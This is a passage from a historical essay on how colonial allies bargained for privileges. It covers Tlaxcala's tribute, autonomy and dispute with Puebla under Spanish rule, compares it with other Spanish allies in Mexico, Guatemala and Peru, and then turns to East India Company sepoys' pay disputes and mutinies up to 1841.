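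In response, the viceroy's government took tribute collection away from the cabildo in 1641 and gave it to the Spanish governor. That governor's successor lost 8,000 pesos within a year. The government then returned collection to the cabildo, which did not recover the tribute chest until 1650.

The sharpest break came in 1670, when the viceroy's officials introduced a tax on pulque, the fermented juice of the maguey plant, and drew up a new roll of taxpayers that they would administer themselves. The cabildo sent delegations to Mexico City with its collection of royal orders. Officials arrested the indigenous governor to finish the roll without him. They told the commoners that each person's payment would drop from five pesos to two, and the commoners celebrated the roll as a victory over their own nobles. Some refused to take part in the province's communal festival. The lower rate did not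 last, because the officials had counted more people than lived in the province.

The commoners were duped, as Guzmán Ortiz writes, but their anger at the cabildo is easy to understand. Even with maize at a peso a fanega and the cabildo's own low count of 1623, the two quotas came to only a little over two pesos a head. Other levies, arrears and what the collectors took for themselves presumably made up the rest of the five pesos.

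Spanish landowners also increased the burden. The cabildo was responsible for the tribute of the *gañanes*, labourers who lived and worked on the estates, and in the 1680s it complained that the owners were not declaring them. Under a quota, an undeclared worker's neighbours had to pay his share. The cabildo forced the owners to declare their labourers and settle accounts with them, as some had gone twenty or twenty-five years without a reckoning of their wages. In this dispute the nobles and commoners shared an interest, and the indigenous government did its people some good.

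Tlaxcala's nobles and commoners were on opposite sides in June 1692, when commoners short of maize and wheat attacked Spaniards in Tlaxcala and set fire to the palace. The cabildo supported the Spanish governor. It wrote to the king that no nobles had taken part and that the rioters were drunk and mostly outsiders, and it obtained new marks of royal favour for its loyalty. The nobles were still acting as the crown's allies against Tlaxcalan commoners 170 years after the siege of Tenochtitlan.

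Portillo Valdés (2014), in *Fuero indio*, a history of Tlaxcala's autonomy between 1787 and 1824, notes that the leading families were exempt from tribute by the 1780s and that a major royal ordinance of 1786 left their exemption in place. The cabildo had claimed this privilege for all Tlaxcalans in 1565, but it eventually went to the nobles who sat on the cabildo.

Portillo Valdés also describes litigation in the 1720s over who owned Tlaxcala's privileges. One argument was that they belonged to everyone born there, just as everyone born in Biscay, in northern Spain, counted as noble. The noble families kept the privileges for the descendants of the old lords. But in 1788, when the same families needed the privileges to defend the province against Puebla, they told the viceroy that the crown had ennobled the whole Tlaxcalan nation.

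### What the crown wrote into law

Most people gained nothing from the exemption in the end, but Tlaxcala kept its political privileges. No Spaniard ever held it in encomienda. Its cabildo remained under indigenous control, though some members were of mixed descent, and governed the province under rules that a royal judge had drawn up with the local nobles in 1545.

In 1681 the crown printed the *Recopilación*, a code of the laws in force in its American territories, with a group of laws about Tlaxcala alone. Guzmán Ortiz counts seven and Portillo Valdés five. The ones that they cite are numbered between 39 and 45, which fits a total of seven. Through them the king:

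- told his viceroys to honour and favour the Indians of Tlaxcala;
- bound Spanish officials to respect the rules of 1545;
- required the governor of the Indians to be a native of the province;
- prohibited monopolies on the sale of wine and meat there;
- allowed the cabildo to write to him directly, without going through the viceroy or the courts.

None of the laws that either historian describes has anything to do with tribute.

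The printed law was not always enforced. Under the cabildo's own rules, only nobles from the four chief towns could sit on it. In 1658 Nicolás Méndez de Luna, a man of mixed descent, obtained an order admitting him to the nobility. By 1661 he was a magistrate on the cabildo, and in 1663 the viceroy's government made him governor of the Indians, a post he held for six years and then again from 1673. But the cabildo could cite a code that every Spanish judge owned, which was much better than relying on seventeen old soldiers' memories of a conversation with Cortés. The right to write to the king proved the most useful of all a century later.

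### The fight with Puebla

In 1786 the ministers of Charles III reorganised New Spain into large districts under *intendants*, officials with wide powers over taxes, justice and the army. Their ordinance made Tlaxcala a subordinate part of the district of Puebla. The intendant there, Manuel de Flon, was a soldier who took the ordinance literally. In November 1787 he told Tlaxcala to hold its next elections under the rules for ordinary Indian villages.

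The cabildo had already asked the king that June either to move the seat of the intendancy to Tlaxcala or to give the province a separate military government, like those that Veracruz and several other places had kept. In October Madrid provisionally ordered that nobody disturb Tlaxcala's privileges until the court had decided. Flon would have won at once if the question had been whether Tlaxcala must obey the ordinance, but the order turned the case into a dispute over jurisdiction, in which old privileges counted as evidence. The cabildo had many documents recording such privileges, and it produced Philip II's order of 1563 confirming its form of government.

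Flon now argued that whatever the kings had granted, the Tlaxcalans and their governors had wasted it. He said the city flooded whenever its river rose and the government served a handful of people. Puebla's supporters also pointed out that the city of Tlaxcala was hardly Indian any more. According to figures from 1793, Europeans and creoles (people of Spanish descent born in America) made up 46 per cent of its inhabitants and Indians 28 per cent, though the countryside remained mostly Indian. A royal lawyer who inspected the province was so unimpressed that he proposed abolishing what was left of the indigenous government and compensating the Tlaxcalans for it.

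Tlaxcala still won. In 1791 the crown classed it as a military government answerable to the viceroy and left its elections unchanged. On 2 May 1793 it separated the province from Puebla permanently. In 1804 the decision still puzzled Flon.

Much of the credit belongs to the province's Spanish governor, Francisco de Lissa, although he was not a model official. Within three years of taking office, he had bought an estate for 31,000 pesos. In 1790 he survived an inquiry into his conduct that, in Portillo Valdés's opinion, would probably have ended his career if the judge had been even slightly honest. He and the cabildo supported each other throughout.

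Creole landowners and merchants had reasons to prefer Lissa to Flon. Indians did not pay the sales tax, and Lissa interpreted their exemption so generously that other people's businesses benefited too. Spaniards owned nearly 70 per cent of the province's 1,140 looms. Most of the cotton that Indians brought in went to those looms, and when the tax collector tried to charge duty on it, Lissa stopped him.

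Imperial politics also helped. José de Gálvez, the minister behind the ordinance, died in 1787. Revillagigedo, who became viceroy in 1789, wanted to take power back from the intendants and was increasingly at odds with Flon. Portillo Valdés gives weight to these politics and to the cabildo's skill in retelling the story of its alliance with Cortés.

By 1793 the crown hardly needed Tlaxcala, so it was not keeping the old bargain to secure present or future help. The bargain survived because the cabildo had it in writing, the officials who might have overridden it were fighting one another, and many Spaniards had come to profit from it.

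The indigenous government ended in 1820 and 1821, as constitutional rule replaced the old order and Mexico became independent, but the province survived. Tlaxcala had counted as a separate province when Spain's first constitutional parliament met at Cádiz, and it had its own deputy there, José Miguel Guridi Alcocer. In 1824 the Mexican republic made it a federal territory instead of joining it to Puebla. It became a state in 1857 and is still the smallest in the country.

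### How much the privileges were worth

Gibson thought that the privileges had meant little for social life in Tlaxcala. He especially criticized writers who believed the privileges had saved the province from depopulation, since no royal order could make anyone immune to an epidemic. He placed the good years around 1550, when the province still had many Indians and few Spaniards and the cabildo could keep outsiders at a distance. By 1600 the province had more masters and fewer workers, neither the king nor the local lords could collect what they were owed, and some Tlaxcalans were trying to escape by joining colonies in the north.

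Martínez Baracs (1998), in *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700*, accepts that the privileges did not spare the Tlaxcalans the common fate of indigenous communities in New Spain. But she argues that the privileges did preserve the province as a political unit with most of its territory, and she considers the escape from Puebla its greatest success. She adds that Tlaxcala first had to hold together to achieve this, because some of its towns had worked with Spaniards to break away from the capital.

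Portillo Valdés compares Tlaxcala with the Basque provinces of Spain, which kept their own laws and institutions on the ground that they had joined the monarchy by agreement. In his view, it matters little whether Cortés really promised anything, because the crown came to treat Tlaxcala as though he had. He concedes that royal officials changed Tlaxcala's privileges much more freely than Basque ones, because they doubted that Indians were fit to govern themselves.

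The three accounts largely agree on the facts. Gibson studied what happened to people's taxes, labour and land up to about 1600, while the other two studied the province as an institution over a longer period. The autonomy was real, and an ally that still governed its own territory 270 years after the war did much better than the model of the commitment problem predicts.

The cabildo was also a smaller gain than it looks. Martínez Baracs points out that indigenous cabildos were the usual form of local government in central Mexico, so Tlaxcala would very likely have had one even if it had never helped Cortés. The alliance won it a cabildo with authority over a whole province, and a legal status strong enough to withstand the reforms of the 1780s. The crown could leave these in place at little cost, whereas exempting the province from tribute would have cost 8,000 fanegas a year and, after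 1593, another 8,000 pesos.

Commoners left few statements of their own, so it is harder to judge how much the autonomy was worth to them. The behaviour of Santa Cruz in the 1620s and of the crowds who welcomed the tax roll of 1670 suggests that many would have given it up to pay less. The few families who held the offices gained most from it. Commoners benefited most clearly from the absence of encomienda, though they still owed tribute to the king.

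## Why other allies of the Spanish fared better or worse

Tlaxcala sent a great many soldiers, petitioned for more than a century and remained useful to the Spaniards for decades after the siege of Tenochtitlan. It is hard to tell from its history alone which of these earned its privileges. Other peoples who helped the Spaniards had only some of these advantages.

### Huejotzingo

Huejotzingo, Tlaxcala's neighbour and rival, also fought for Cortés. In 1560 its council made its case to Philip II in the *Letter to the King of Spain*. The council members wrote that they had gone twenty leagues to greet Cortés, carried wounded Spaniards on their backs, supplied wood and pitch for the warships, and later joined campaigns from Pánuco to Guatemala.

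Tlaxcala made much the same claims, and the council evidently expected the king to compare them with its own. It told him that the Tlaxcalans had fought the Spaniards for fifteen days, a fact that Tlaxcala's own envoys preferred to leave out. It added that several Tlaxcalan nobles had been hanged for making war badly.

The council wrote to the king because royal officials were raising its money tribute from 2,050 pesos a year to 14,800, on top of the maize it already owed, but he did not help.

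Huejotzingo had done worse than Tlaxcala from the start. Cortés put it in encomienda as part of his own estates, and the crown took it over only in 1532. It did win one important case. According to World History Commons, colonial administrators overtaxed the town while Cortés was away in 1529 and 1530. The town joined his lawsuit against them, and in 1538 the king's court ordered two-thirds of the tribute returned. In that case Huejotzingo had a famous co-plaintiff whose own income was at stake. By 1560 Cortés was dead, and the town's council recalled that he had promised to speak for it at court, but "perhaps before you he forgot us".

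It also told the king that it could not afford to send anyone to Spain. Tlaxcala's nobles sent envoys two years later on borrowed money. Money and experience with petitioning explain part of the difference between the two towns, but probably not the largest part. Cortés had kept Tlaxcala out of encomienda by 1524, before it sent its first envoys, and the envoys of 1562 won no relief from tribute either.

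Huaquechula, a smaller town to the south, did better by asking for less. Tlaxcala later said that Huaquechula was one of the places Cortés had promised to the Tlaxcalans. The anthropologist Avis Mysyk finds that Huaquechula defended itself fairly successfully against settlers who wanted its land and labour. It asked for protection of its lands in 1535 and 1545 in language much like Tlaxcala's, though she notes that such language was becoming less effective by the middle of the century. Protecting a town from settlers also cost the crown much less than giving up tribute.

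### The conquerors who settled in Guatemala

Thousands of soldiers from central Mexico and Oaxaca invaded Central America with Pedro de Alvarado in 1524 and with his brother Jorge in 1527. Most were Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl), but some were Zapotecs and Mixtecs. Bernal Díaz mentioned only 300 of them. Matthew (2015), in *«Por ser valientes»*, thinks that number may be right for the day Pedro left Mexico City, but many more joined on the road. A Tlaxcalan witness remembered two or three thousand setting out from Tehuantepec.

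After the first victories, the Spaniards persuaded many of these men to stay. *Colonizaciones tlaxcaltecas* (Martínez Baracs 1993) describes their main settlement, Ciudad Vieja, as a garrison meant to keep the peace and fight again if the Maya rebelled. By staying, the settlers lost what they could have fallen back on at home. Francisco de Oñate, a Tlaxcalan noble, complained that he had lost his inheritance there while looking after Spanish interests in Guatemala.

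A royal order of 1532 protected them from encomienda, and another of 1539 freed them from tribute and forced labour, but colonial officials did not respect the exemption. A governor later tried to put the settlers on the tribute rolls. In January 1564 Oñate and another leader, Juan de Tapia, replied with a probanza, in which twenty-two Spaniards and seven Nahuas testified. Some of the Spaniards were original conquistadors who now sat on the city council of Santiago, the Spanish capital.

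The following January the governor sent the file to Spain and ordered the settlers to pay like everyone else in the meantime. They sent a delegation to Mexico City to protest. In February 1571 the Council of the Indies ruled against them. They appealed, got permission to start again, and finished a second probanza in 1573. The whole file runs to 423 folios.

The petitioners changed their argument between the two probanzas. By the end of 1564 they were speaking for nearly all the indigenous conquerors, including some of the Maya who had fought on the Spanish side. After the refusal they dropped the Maya. In the new questions, they asked witnesses to confirm that the Nahuas, Zapotecs and Mixtecs had been nobles and warriors who paid no tribute before the conquest, and that they were the equals of the Spanish conquerors. Matthew suggests that the petitioners felt betrayed, and she finds some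 of the questions almost desperate. Narrowing the claim was also a sensible tactic, since the crown would lose less by exempting fewer people.

The settlers won a partial exemption in 1622, nearly a century after Tlaxcalans such as Pedro de la Lona had left with Alvarado. Their descendants kept the lower rate until the end of colonial rule, but they had to keep proving their identity. Richardson (2013), reviewing Matthew's book *Memories of Conquest*, mentions marriage partners and purity of descent among the tests. People in Ciudad Vieja who could not prove that they were descended from the Mexican conquerors paid the full amount.

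### The bargain of 1591

The Spaniards found silver at Zacatecas in 1546. From 1550, the nomadic peoples of the north, whom the Spaniards called Chichimecas, attacked the roads and settlements for forty years. The viceroys wanted loyal, Christian farmers who could also fight.

In 1560 the viceroy asked Tlaxcala for a thousand married men to settle at San Miguel, on the Zacatecas road. The cabildo agreed, but its members then worried about who would take the emigrants' houses and how the children would manage the journey. They said that Tlaxcalans had often gone to distant wars, but the survivors had always expected to come home. No one volunteered, and the viceroy refused the cabildo's offer to send people by force. Within weeks he had given the task to the Otomí of Jilotepec, another allied people, who got tools, freedom from tribute and the right to elect their own officials. Because the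 Otomí would go, he had no reason to offer the Tlaxcalans more.

His son, also called Luis de Velasco, tried again as viceroy in December 1590, this time asking for 400 families. The cabildo drew up a list of demands with the help of two Franciscan friars, and the two sides signed an agreement on 14 March 1591. Martínez Baracs discovered the list in the Mexican national archive, so the demands can be compared with the agreed terms.

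| What the Tlaxcalans asked for | What the agreement gave them |
|---|---|
| Land and neighbourhoods entirely separate from the Spaniards' | Granted, with separation from other Indian peoples as well |
| Permanent freedom from tribute, forced labour and sales tax | Granted |
| Noble status for all the settlers | Whatever noble privileges they already had, which for commoners meant none |
| Arms and saddled horses for the leaders | Granted |
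| No cattle ranches within five leagues | Three leagues for cattle, two for sheep and goats |
| No loss of land, even if it lay empty | Protection of empty land for five years |
| Untaxed markets | Thirty years, renewable |
| Two years' food, and their fields ploughed for them | Two years' food, and ploughs |
| Government from Mexico City rather than Guadalajara | Nothing in writing, though San Esteban got it in practice |
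| For those staying behind, an end to forced labour on Puebla's cathedral | 25 fewer men, out of 65 or 70 a week |

The settlers got most of what mattered to them, including a concession that was not in the agreement. Velasco had chosen Jesuits as priests for the colonies, but the Tlaxcalans refused them and presented a royal order entitling them to Franciscans. Velasco suspected that the friars had put them up to it. He later told the king that he had to give way because the friars could easily have changed the Indians' minds and stopped the departure.

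Tlaxcala, the province they left behind, did badly. Its maize quota did not change, so at half a fanega per taxpayer, the remaining taxpayers would have had to supply the 200 fanegas that the 400 who left no longer owed. The treasury lost none of Tlaxcala's maize by exempting them. Within about two years the same viceroy had imposed the tostón levy on the province. In November 1591 he advised the king to send Tlaxcala a letter of thanks, so that the Tlaxcalans would feel obliged to supply more people. In 1593 he proposed taking some Tlaxcalans without telling them where they were going and settling them at mines short of workers. Martínez Baracs found no sign that he carried this out.

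Velasco negotiated with the Tlaxcalans while they could still refuse to settle the colonies. Once the families had left, the Tlaxcalans at home had nothing more to withhold, and he treated them accordingly. The emigrants kept some bargaining power because the colonies would fail if they deserted or stopped fighting.

### San Esteban

Seventy-one married men and sixteen bachelors went to Saltillo in the north-east, where attacks had reduced the Spanish town to twenty householders. They founded San Esteban de la Nueva Tlaxcala beside it. *Las milicias tlaxcaltecas en Saltillo y Colotlán* (Güereca Durán, 2016) traces their military service over the next two centuries. When raiders stole horses or attacked travellers, San Esteban usually sent eight or ten men, armed at their own expense. In 1721, after about 600 rebels had attacked the town of Monclova, twelve of the thirty men who rode to relieve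 it were Tlaxcalans.

Some of this service was slave-catching. In 1666 the militia came back from one pursuit with 40 prisoners, mostly women and children. Spanish settlers organised other expeditions only to capture people for sale, and Tlaxcalans often took part. San Esteban's Tlaxcalans stayed valuable to the Spaniards partly by helping to capture the peoples they had come to convert.

San Esteban's cabildo also kept good records. It listed the men it had sent out between 1666 and 1670 and asked Spanish officers for certificates of service, which it was still having copied in 1760. It could produce recent certificates from officials who might soon need its soldiers again, whereas the Tlaxcalans of Guatemala had to reconstruct events of forty years earlier from old men's memories.

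San Esteban's freedom from tribute seems to have held much better than Tlaxcala's. But it did not cover work and payments for the church, which became the town's main grievance in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. San Esteban also spent decades in lawsuits over land with its Spanish neighbours, who took their cases to Guadalajara while the Tlaxcalans went to Mexico City. Each court sometimes overruled the other.

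The town lost its special position during the reorganisation of the empire in the late eighteenth century. Officials moved San Esteban from direct rule by Mexico City to the province of Nueva Vizcaya, and in 1787 to Coahuila. Barranco Muñoz (2023), in *La pérdida de privilegios administrativos tlaxcaltecas en el siglo XVIII*, dates the loss of its administrative privileges to between 1786 and 1794. Saltillo absorbed the town in 1834.

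San Esteban lost its privileges while the Spaniards still had a use for its soldiers. Spanish officials were still asking for its militiamen in 1775 and 1778, and raids continued until Mexican independence. In 1591 the 87 Tlaxcalan men had outnumbered Saltillo's Spanish householders by more than four to one, but by the time San Esteban lost its privileges, the north-east had many more settlers who could serve as soldiers.

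### Guards and creditors in Peru

The Cañari came from what is now southern Ecuador and the Chachapoya from the north-eastern Andes of Peru. The Incas had conquered both peoples within living memory and resettled some of them around Cuzco, the Inca capital. Many of these settlers joined Francisco Pizarro after he reached the city in 1533, and they helped his men hold it against a long Inca siege in 1536. The Spaniards exempted the Cañari and Chachapoya of Cuzco from tribute and used them as guards, messengers and police. In 1572 a Cañari executed Túpac Amaru, the last independent Inca ruler, on the viceroy's orders.

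The Cañari who still lived in Ecuador had also helped the Spaniards, in the campaign against Quito in 1534, but they went into encomienda and paid tribute like their neighbours. Comparing them with the exempt Cañari guards at Cuzco gives some of the better evidence that exemption depended on a continuing job, because both groups had fought for the Spaniards. The comparison is imperfect because the guards were also fewer, which made exempting them cheaper, and they lived among the officials who depended on them.

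The Huanca, in the valley of Jauja in central Peru, sought repayment for what they had given the Spaniards. Their lords had kept records from 1533 onwards on *khipus*, the knotted cords Andean officials used for accounts. Around 1560 they had the cords read out before the high court in Lima. The lists covered llamas, maize, cloth, firewood and porters, and distinguished what the Huanca had handed over from what soldiers had looted. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published three of the files in the early 1970s.

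No petitioner in Mexico had evidence this exact. A lord's son, Felipe Guacrapáucar, took the case to Spain and obtained a coat of arms, but the crown does not seem to have repaid the valley, which remained in encomienda. The precise account may even have hurt the case, since the king could see how much repaying the valley would cost him.

### Past and continuing service

| Ally | Service | Claim | What it received | How long that lasted |
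|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huejotzingo | Soldiers and supplies, 1519–21 and after | Lower tribute | A court-ordered refund in 1538, then a sevenfold increase in money tribute | No lasting privilege |
| Mexican conquerors in Guatemala | Invasion from 1524, then garrisons | Full exemption from tribute | Exemption on paper in 1539, partial exemption in 1622 | The second lasted to the end of colonial rule |
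| San Esteban | Frontier settlement and militia from 1591 | Terms agreed before leaving | Exemption and self-government | About two centuries |
| Cañari and Chachapoya at Cuzco | War in the 1530s, then guard duty | Exemption as guards | Exemption from tribute | At least into the seventeenth century |
| Huanca lords | Supplies and porters from 1533 | Repayment | Honours for a few nobles | No known repayment |

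All five allies had served the Spaniards, so service alone cannot explain the differences. Petitioning helped, but it was a poor way to get money for work already done. The allies who helped conquer Guatemala had excellent witnesses but waited 58 years for part of what they wanted, and the Huanca apparently received no repayment even though they had the best accounts.

Allies who were still doing a task for the Spanish did better, as the bargaining model predicts. Even claiming to do one could help. In 1685 the governor of Mexquitic, another of the colonies of 1591, approached the viceroy as captain of its frontier soldiers. He won a ruling that the priest could not demand personal service, and permission to hold bullfights at the town's festival. Güereca Durán thinks his title helped, although she found little evidence of what those soldiers had done.

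San Esteban and the guards at Cuzco also had the advantage of being small groups. San Esteban had negotiated before moving, so its success may owe as much to the timing of the bargain as to the service that followed. Ongoing service did not always protect an ally's land, either. Goyas Mejía (2024), in *Pueblos de indios y tierras en las Fronteras de Colotlán*, finds that land conflicts became more frequent in the eighteenth century around Colotlán, where another of the 1591 colonies had a militia.

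Outcomes in the late eighteenth century are hard to explain with a simple rule. San Esteban was losing its self-government, even though its men still served on the frontier, in the same years that Tlaxcala won its fight with Puebla. Continued service seems to have been a good way to keep an exemption from one year to the next, but written law and powerful friends could protect an ally that was no longer useful.

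Some arrangements for continuing service did not last. Around 1680 the Spaniards made the Babosarigames, a people of the Nazas river in the north, into frontier militiamen. They received land, tools, rations and freedom from tribute, much as the Tlaxcalans had. The alliance ended within about ten years. Güereca Durán attributes such failures to shifting alliances among the northern peoples. The Babosarigames could still leave, which gave them bargaining power but made them less dependable allies than Tlaxcalan farmers hundreds of kilometres from home.

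Five cases are too few to separate all these causes, and most of the evidence comes from petitioners, so allies who got nothing and never petitioned are largely missing. In 1530 and 1531 the conquistador Nuño de Guzmán took soldiers from Tlaxcala and Huejotzingo on an expedition to the north-west, and enslaved them. His interpreter, García del Pilar, reported that of 1,200 Tlaxcalans no more than twenty survived, nearly all of them left behind in chains at Culiacán. Some had carried the Spaniards' baggage for two years and begged to go home to their wives and children. Guzmán needed them throughout the march, but they were far from home and had no way to refuse.

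## How sepoys bargained by refusing orders, 1764 to 1856

The East India Company's sepoys were better placed to refuse orders than the Tlaxcalans whom Guzmán marched to Culiacán, because the Company had few other troops to send against them. The Company divided British India into three "presidencies", Bengal, Madras and Bombay, each with its own army. Just before the revolt of 1857, the Bengal presidency had 135,767 Indian soldiers and 24,366 Europeans, according to *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David 2001).

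The Bengal army's sepoys first mutinied over money in 1764, when the army was seven years old, according to *The Sipahi Army*, ibiblio's transcription of part of a history by the Victorian historian John Kaye. In 1844 the governor-general, Sir Henry Hardinge, observed that Indian soldiers saw collective refusal as a "means to obtain a justifiable end", not as disloyalty.

### What the Company offered

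An infantry sepoy's basic pay was 7 rupees a month, or 14 shillings. A field labourer earned between 2 and 6 rupees and a carpenter between 5 and 10, so the pay was decent but not generous. Its main advantage was reliability, since Indian princes usually paid their soldiers months late, as Herring points out in *Military Origins of the Sepoy Mutiny*. On the march or in the field, a sepoy also drew *batta*, an allowance for service away from his ordinary station, which added a rupee and a half in Bengal.

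A sepoy could also look forward to a pension. From 1837 the Company paid 4 rupees a month to a man with fifteen years' service whom doctors judged unfit. It paid 7 rupees to men with forty years' service, to those disabled by wounds, and to the families of those killed in action. By one count it had 22,381 military pensioners in the Bengal presidency, more than one for every four men serving. William Sleeman, a British official, thought the pension was probably the strongest bond between the government and its Indian soldiers.

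But the Bengal army's medical boards were slow to grant pensions. The army's chief legal officer, Keith Young, wrote in 1857 that a man had no chance of one "as long as he can put one foot before another". He knew of a regiment in which the board had rejected every applicant except one, who died before his papers were ready.

Besides pay, service gave sepoys legal advantages. A sepoy on leave could have his lawsuit heard before other people's, which Kaye considered a prodigious advantage because the courts were slow. In Oudh, the independent kingdom in northern India that supplied most of the Bengal infantry, a sepoy could send a petition through his commanding officer to the British representative at court. Sitaram Pandy joined up in 1812. According to his memoir, his father agreed to let him go because the family was fighting a lawsuit over a mango grove. David accepts the memoir as genuine,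 although other historians have doubted it.

A sepoy's basic pay of 7 rupees a month was the same in 1857 as around 1800, and the government did not raise it until 1895. The price of grain nearly doubled between 1796 and 1852, so 7 rupees bought little more in 1852 than 3½ had in 1796. Ploughmen's wages had kept up with prices. In 1837 the Company introduced long-service pay of 1 extra rupee a month after sixteen years and 2 after twenty, but even a veteran on 9 rupees could buy less grain in 1852 than a new recruit could in 1796.

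The sepoy used this to buy his food and part of his uniform, and to have his baggage carried on the march, which generally cost more than his marching allowance. Many Bengal sepoys sent as much as three-quarters of their pay home. An Indian officer reckoned in 1838 that a careful man could live on 2 or 3 rupees a month, so losing an allowance of 2 rupees was a serious matter.

### High-caste recruits and what they had to defend

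High-caste Hindus made up 78 per cent of a new battalion that the Company raised at Benares in 1814 and 1815. Some were Brahmins, members of the priestly caste, many of whom had long since turned to farming and soldiering. The rest were Rajputs, a caste of warriors and landholders. British officials believed that the wheat-eating people of northern India made bigger and more martial soldiers than the rice-eaters further south and east. They also assumed that men from respectable families would be loyal. An army of high-caste men also made the Company look more like a legitimate Indian ruler.

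To attract and keep high-caste Hindus, the Bengal army let them cook for themselves and eat apart, and encouraged British officers to attend their religious festivals. Many of these men believed that a sea voyage would make them lose their caste, so in 1779 the governor-general, Warren Hastings, sent reinforcements to Bombay by the slower overland route. As late as 1856 only six of Bengal's 74 infantry regiments had enlisted on terms that allowed the Company to send them overseas.

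By the early nineteenth century the army found most of its recruits by having sepoys on leave bring young men back from their own villages. The sepoys brought relatives and men of their own caste. The Dutch historian Dirk Kolff has compared the result to a closed shop, and its members defended it. In the late 1830s Rajputs and Brahmins bullied the lower-caste recruits out of the newly raised Hurriana Light Infantry. Each of those recruits was, in the terms of the worked bargain, a second ally who might do the same job for less.

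David argues that caste rules were partly a British creation, which sepoys used as cover when they objected to low pay or a dangerous posting. He notes that 7,000 Bengal sepoys volunteered to fight the French in Mauritius and Java in 1811, and that the Bombay army, about a quarter of it high-caste men from northern India, sailed wherever it was ordered. Other historians of the Bengal army, such as Amiya Barat and Seema Alavi, are more inclined to accept the religious objections as sincere. Religious and practical grievances are hard to separate because observing caste cost money. A man who could not share a cooking pot or drinking vessel had to have his own carried to the war.

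### Nine decades of refusals

These were the main confrontations before 1857:

| Year and place | What the sepoys wanted | Who took part | Punishment | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1764, Patna and nearby | A fair share of reward money | At least one whole battalion, and men of others | About 30 men blown from guns | Better terms on the money, granted before the executions |
| 1806, Vellore | An end to new dress rules | The garrison's three battalions | About 350 sepoys dead, a few executions afterwards | Withdrawal of the rules |
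| 1824, Barrackpore | Transport, double batta, no sea voyage | The 47th Bengal regiment | Artillery fire, hangings, removal of the regiment from the Army List | An offer of cattle before the shooting |
| 1841, Secunderabad and Asirgarh | Restoration of batta | Nearly 300 men of the 32nd Madras regiment, and men of others | Courts martial, dismissals, loss of good-conduct pay | Amnesty for most, and an inquiry into living costs |
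| 1844, Sind and its approaches | The wartime allowances | Four Bengal infantry regiments and some cavalry and artillery | Disbandment of the 34th, 38 sentences in the 64th, 281 discharges | A smaller special allowance in 1845 |
| 1849–50, Punjab | Batta lost when the province became British | The 13th, 22nd and 66th Bengal regiments | Disbandment of the 66th | More compensation for dear food |
| 1852, Barrackpore and Calcutta | Not to go to Burma by sea | The 38th Bengal regiment | No formal punishment, but a posting to unhealthy Dacca | They did not sail |

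Mir Jafar, the ruler of Bengal, had promised the army a gift of money, and in 1764 the white troops mutinied because it was late. When the money came, the sepoys thought they were being cheated of their share, so they followed the white troops' example and mutinied. They won a concession, and the historian John Kaye thought their complaint was just. Later that year, one battalion locked up its British officers and vowed to serve no more.

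A court martial condemned 24 men. Major Hector Munro, who commanded the Bengal army, began having them tied to the muzzles of cannon and blown apart in front of the other troops. When British officers warned him that their sepoys would not let this continue, he had the guns loaded with grapeshot and placed European soldiers on both sides of them. He ordered the sepoys to lay down their muskets and step back, moved the Europeans between the sepoys and their weapons, and resumed the executions. Twenty men died there, and Kaye adds ten executions elsewhere. FIBIS's *Patna Mutiny*, an entry in a family-history wiki, gives a total of 28.

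Munro's sepoys greatly outnumbered his Europeans, but this did not help them. A regiment that stayed in its huts and refused to march could be very hard to deal with, though it lost its bargaining power once it stood on an open parade ground facing loaded cannon.

### Hats at Vellore, bullocks at Barrackpore

In 1806 the commander of the Madras army, Sir John Cradock, overruled his advisers and issued new dress rules. The rules required sepoys to shave to a regulation pattern, give up their earrings and caste marks, and wear a round hat with a leather cockade. The sepoys suspected that the leather came from cows or pigs, and they used "hat-wearer" to mean a Christian. When troops at Vellore, west of Madras, protested in May, the army kept the hat, moved the troops elsewhere, and sentenced two leaders to a flogging.

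On the night of 10 July the sepoys at Vellore attacked the Europeans in the fort. According to The Victorian Web, the garrison consisted of three Madras battalions and only four companies of British infantry. More than 100 Europeans died, some in their hospital beds, before cavalry from nearby Arcot retook the fort that morning. The government then abandoned the dress rules. It executed only a few of the killers, and the Company's superiors in London dismissed the governor, the adjutant-general and Cradock.

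Vellore was an armed rising, and the dispute over hats may not fully explain it. The sons of Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore whom the British had killed in 1799, were living in the fort, and one of them encouraged the mutineers in person. David notes that unrest continued at other stations after the dress rules were withdrawn. At Hyderabad, where the British commander had also given way on dress, some sepoys took off their leather neck-stocks and threw them on the ground. The commander then paraded his European troops and artillery, arrested four Indian officers, and had no more trouble. British officers who opposed concessions could cite incidents like this, in which sepoys won one demand and immediately tried another.

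In 1824 the sepoys of the 47th regiment at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, had orders to march to the war in Burma, but the army could not supply bullocks for the baggage and told the men to find their own. Hardly any were left to buy. The men had also heard of a British defeat on the frontier, and a rumour that they would have to go by sea. Their colonel offered to pay for cattle himself, and the government offered to advance funds, but by then the men also wanted double batta and a promise that they would not sail.

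On 2 November the commander-in-chief, Sir Edward Paget, confronted the sepoys with two European regiments and a battery of artillery and told them to march or lay down their arms. When they did neither, the guns fired. The sepoys ran for the river, where some drowned. The muskets they left behind turned out to be unloaded. Paget's courts hanged some of the leaders, and the army struck the regiment off its list.

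Kaye believed that a few well-chosen sentences of Hindustani would have ended the affair peacefully. George Malleson, who edited his history, disagreed in the footnotes, noting that officers who spoke the language very well had talked to their men in 1857 without success. A speech did work soon after Barrackpore, when high-caste sepoys in Arakan, on the Burmese coast, objected to building their own barracks. They dropped their objection after a general addressed them through a gifted translator, though they had also heard what Paget's guns had done.

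### Conquest as a pay cut

Batta, the extra pay soldiers received in enemy country, caused most of the later trouble, largely because of the Company's victories. Once the Company annexed a country, it counted as British territory and the extra pay stopped. Sepoys who had helped win the war lost part of their income, though they were still serving just as far from home.

The Company also cut sepoys' allowances to save money, without any conquest. In 1837 it put all three armies on Bengal's scale of field allowances, the lowest of the three, and ended the 3 rupees a month that Madras sepoys had received for serving outside their own presidency. In December 1841, according to Scroll.in, Madras sepoys at Secunderabad and Asirgarh refused their pay because it no longer included the allowance (batta) for distant service. Nearly 300 men of the 32nd regiment held out, but they laid down their arms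 when ordered, and a party of Europeans took them prisoner.

General James Fraser, the British representative at Hyderabad, took the unusual step of checking whether the men were right. He collected prices and drew up monthly budgets for a soldier with a wife and two children, including rice, lamp oil and betel nut. Senior officials in Madras and London also thought the punishments had been too harsh. The governor of Madras remarked that the government had taken batta from the sepoys while granting it to European officers posted away from their home presidency.

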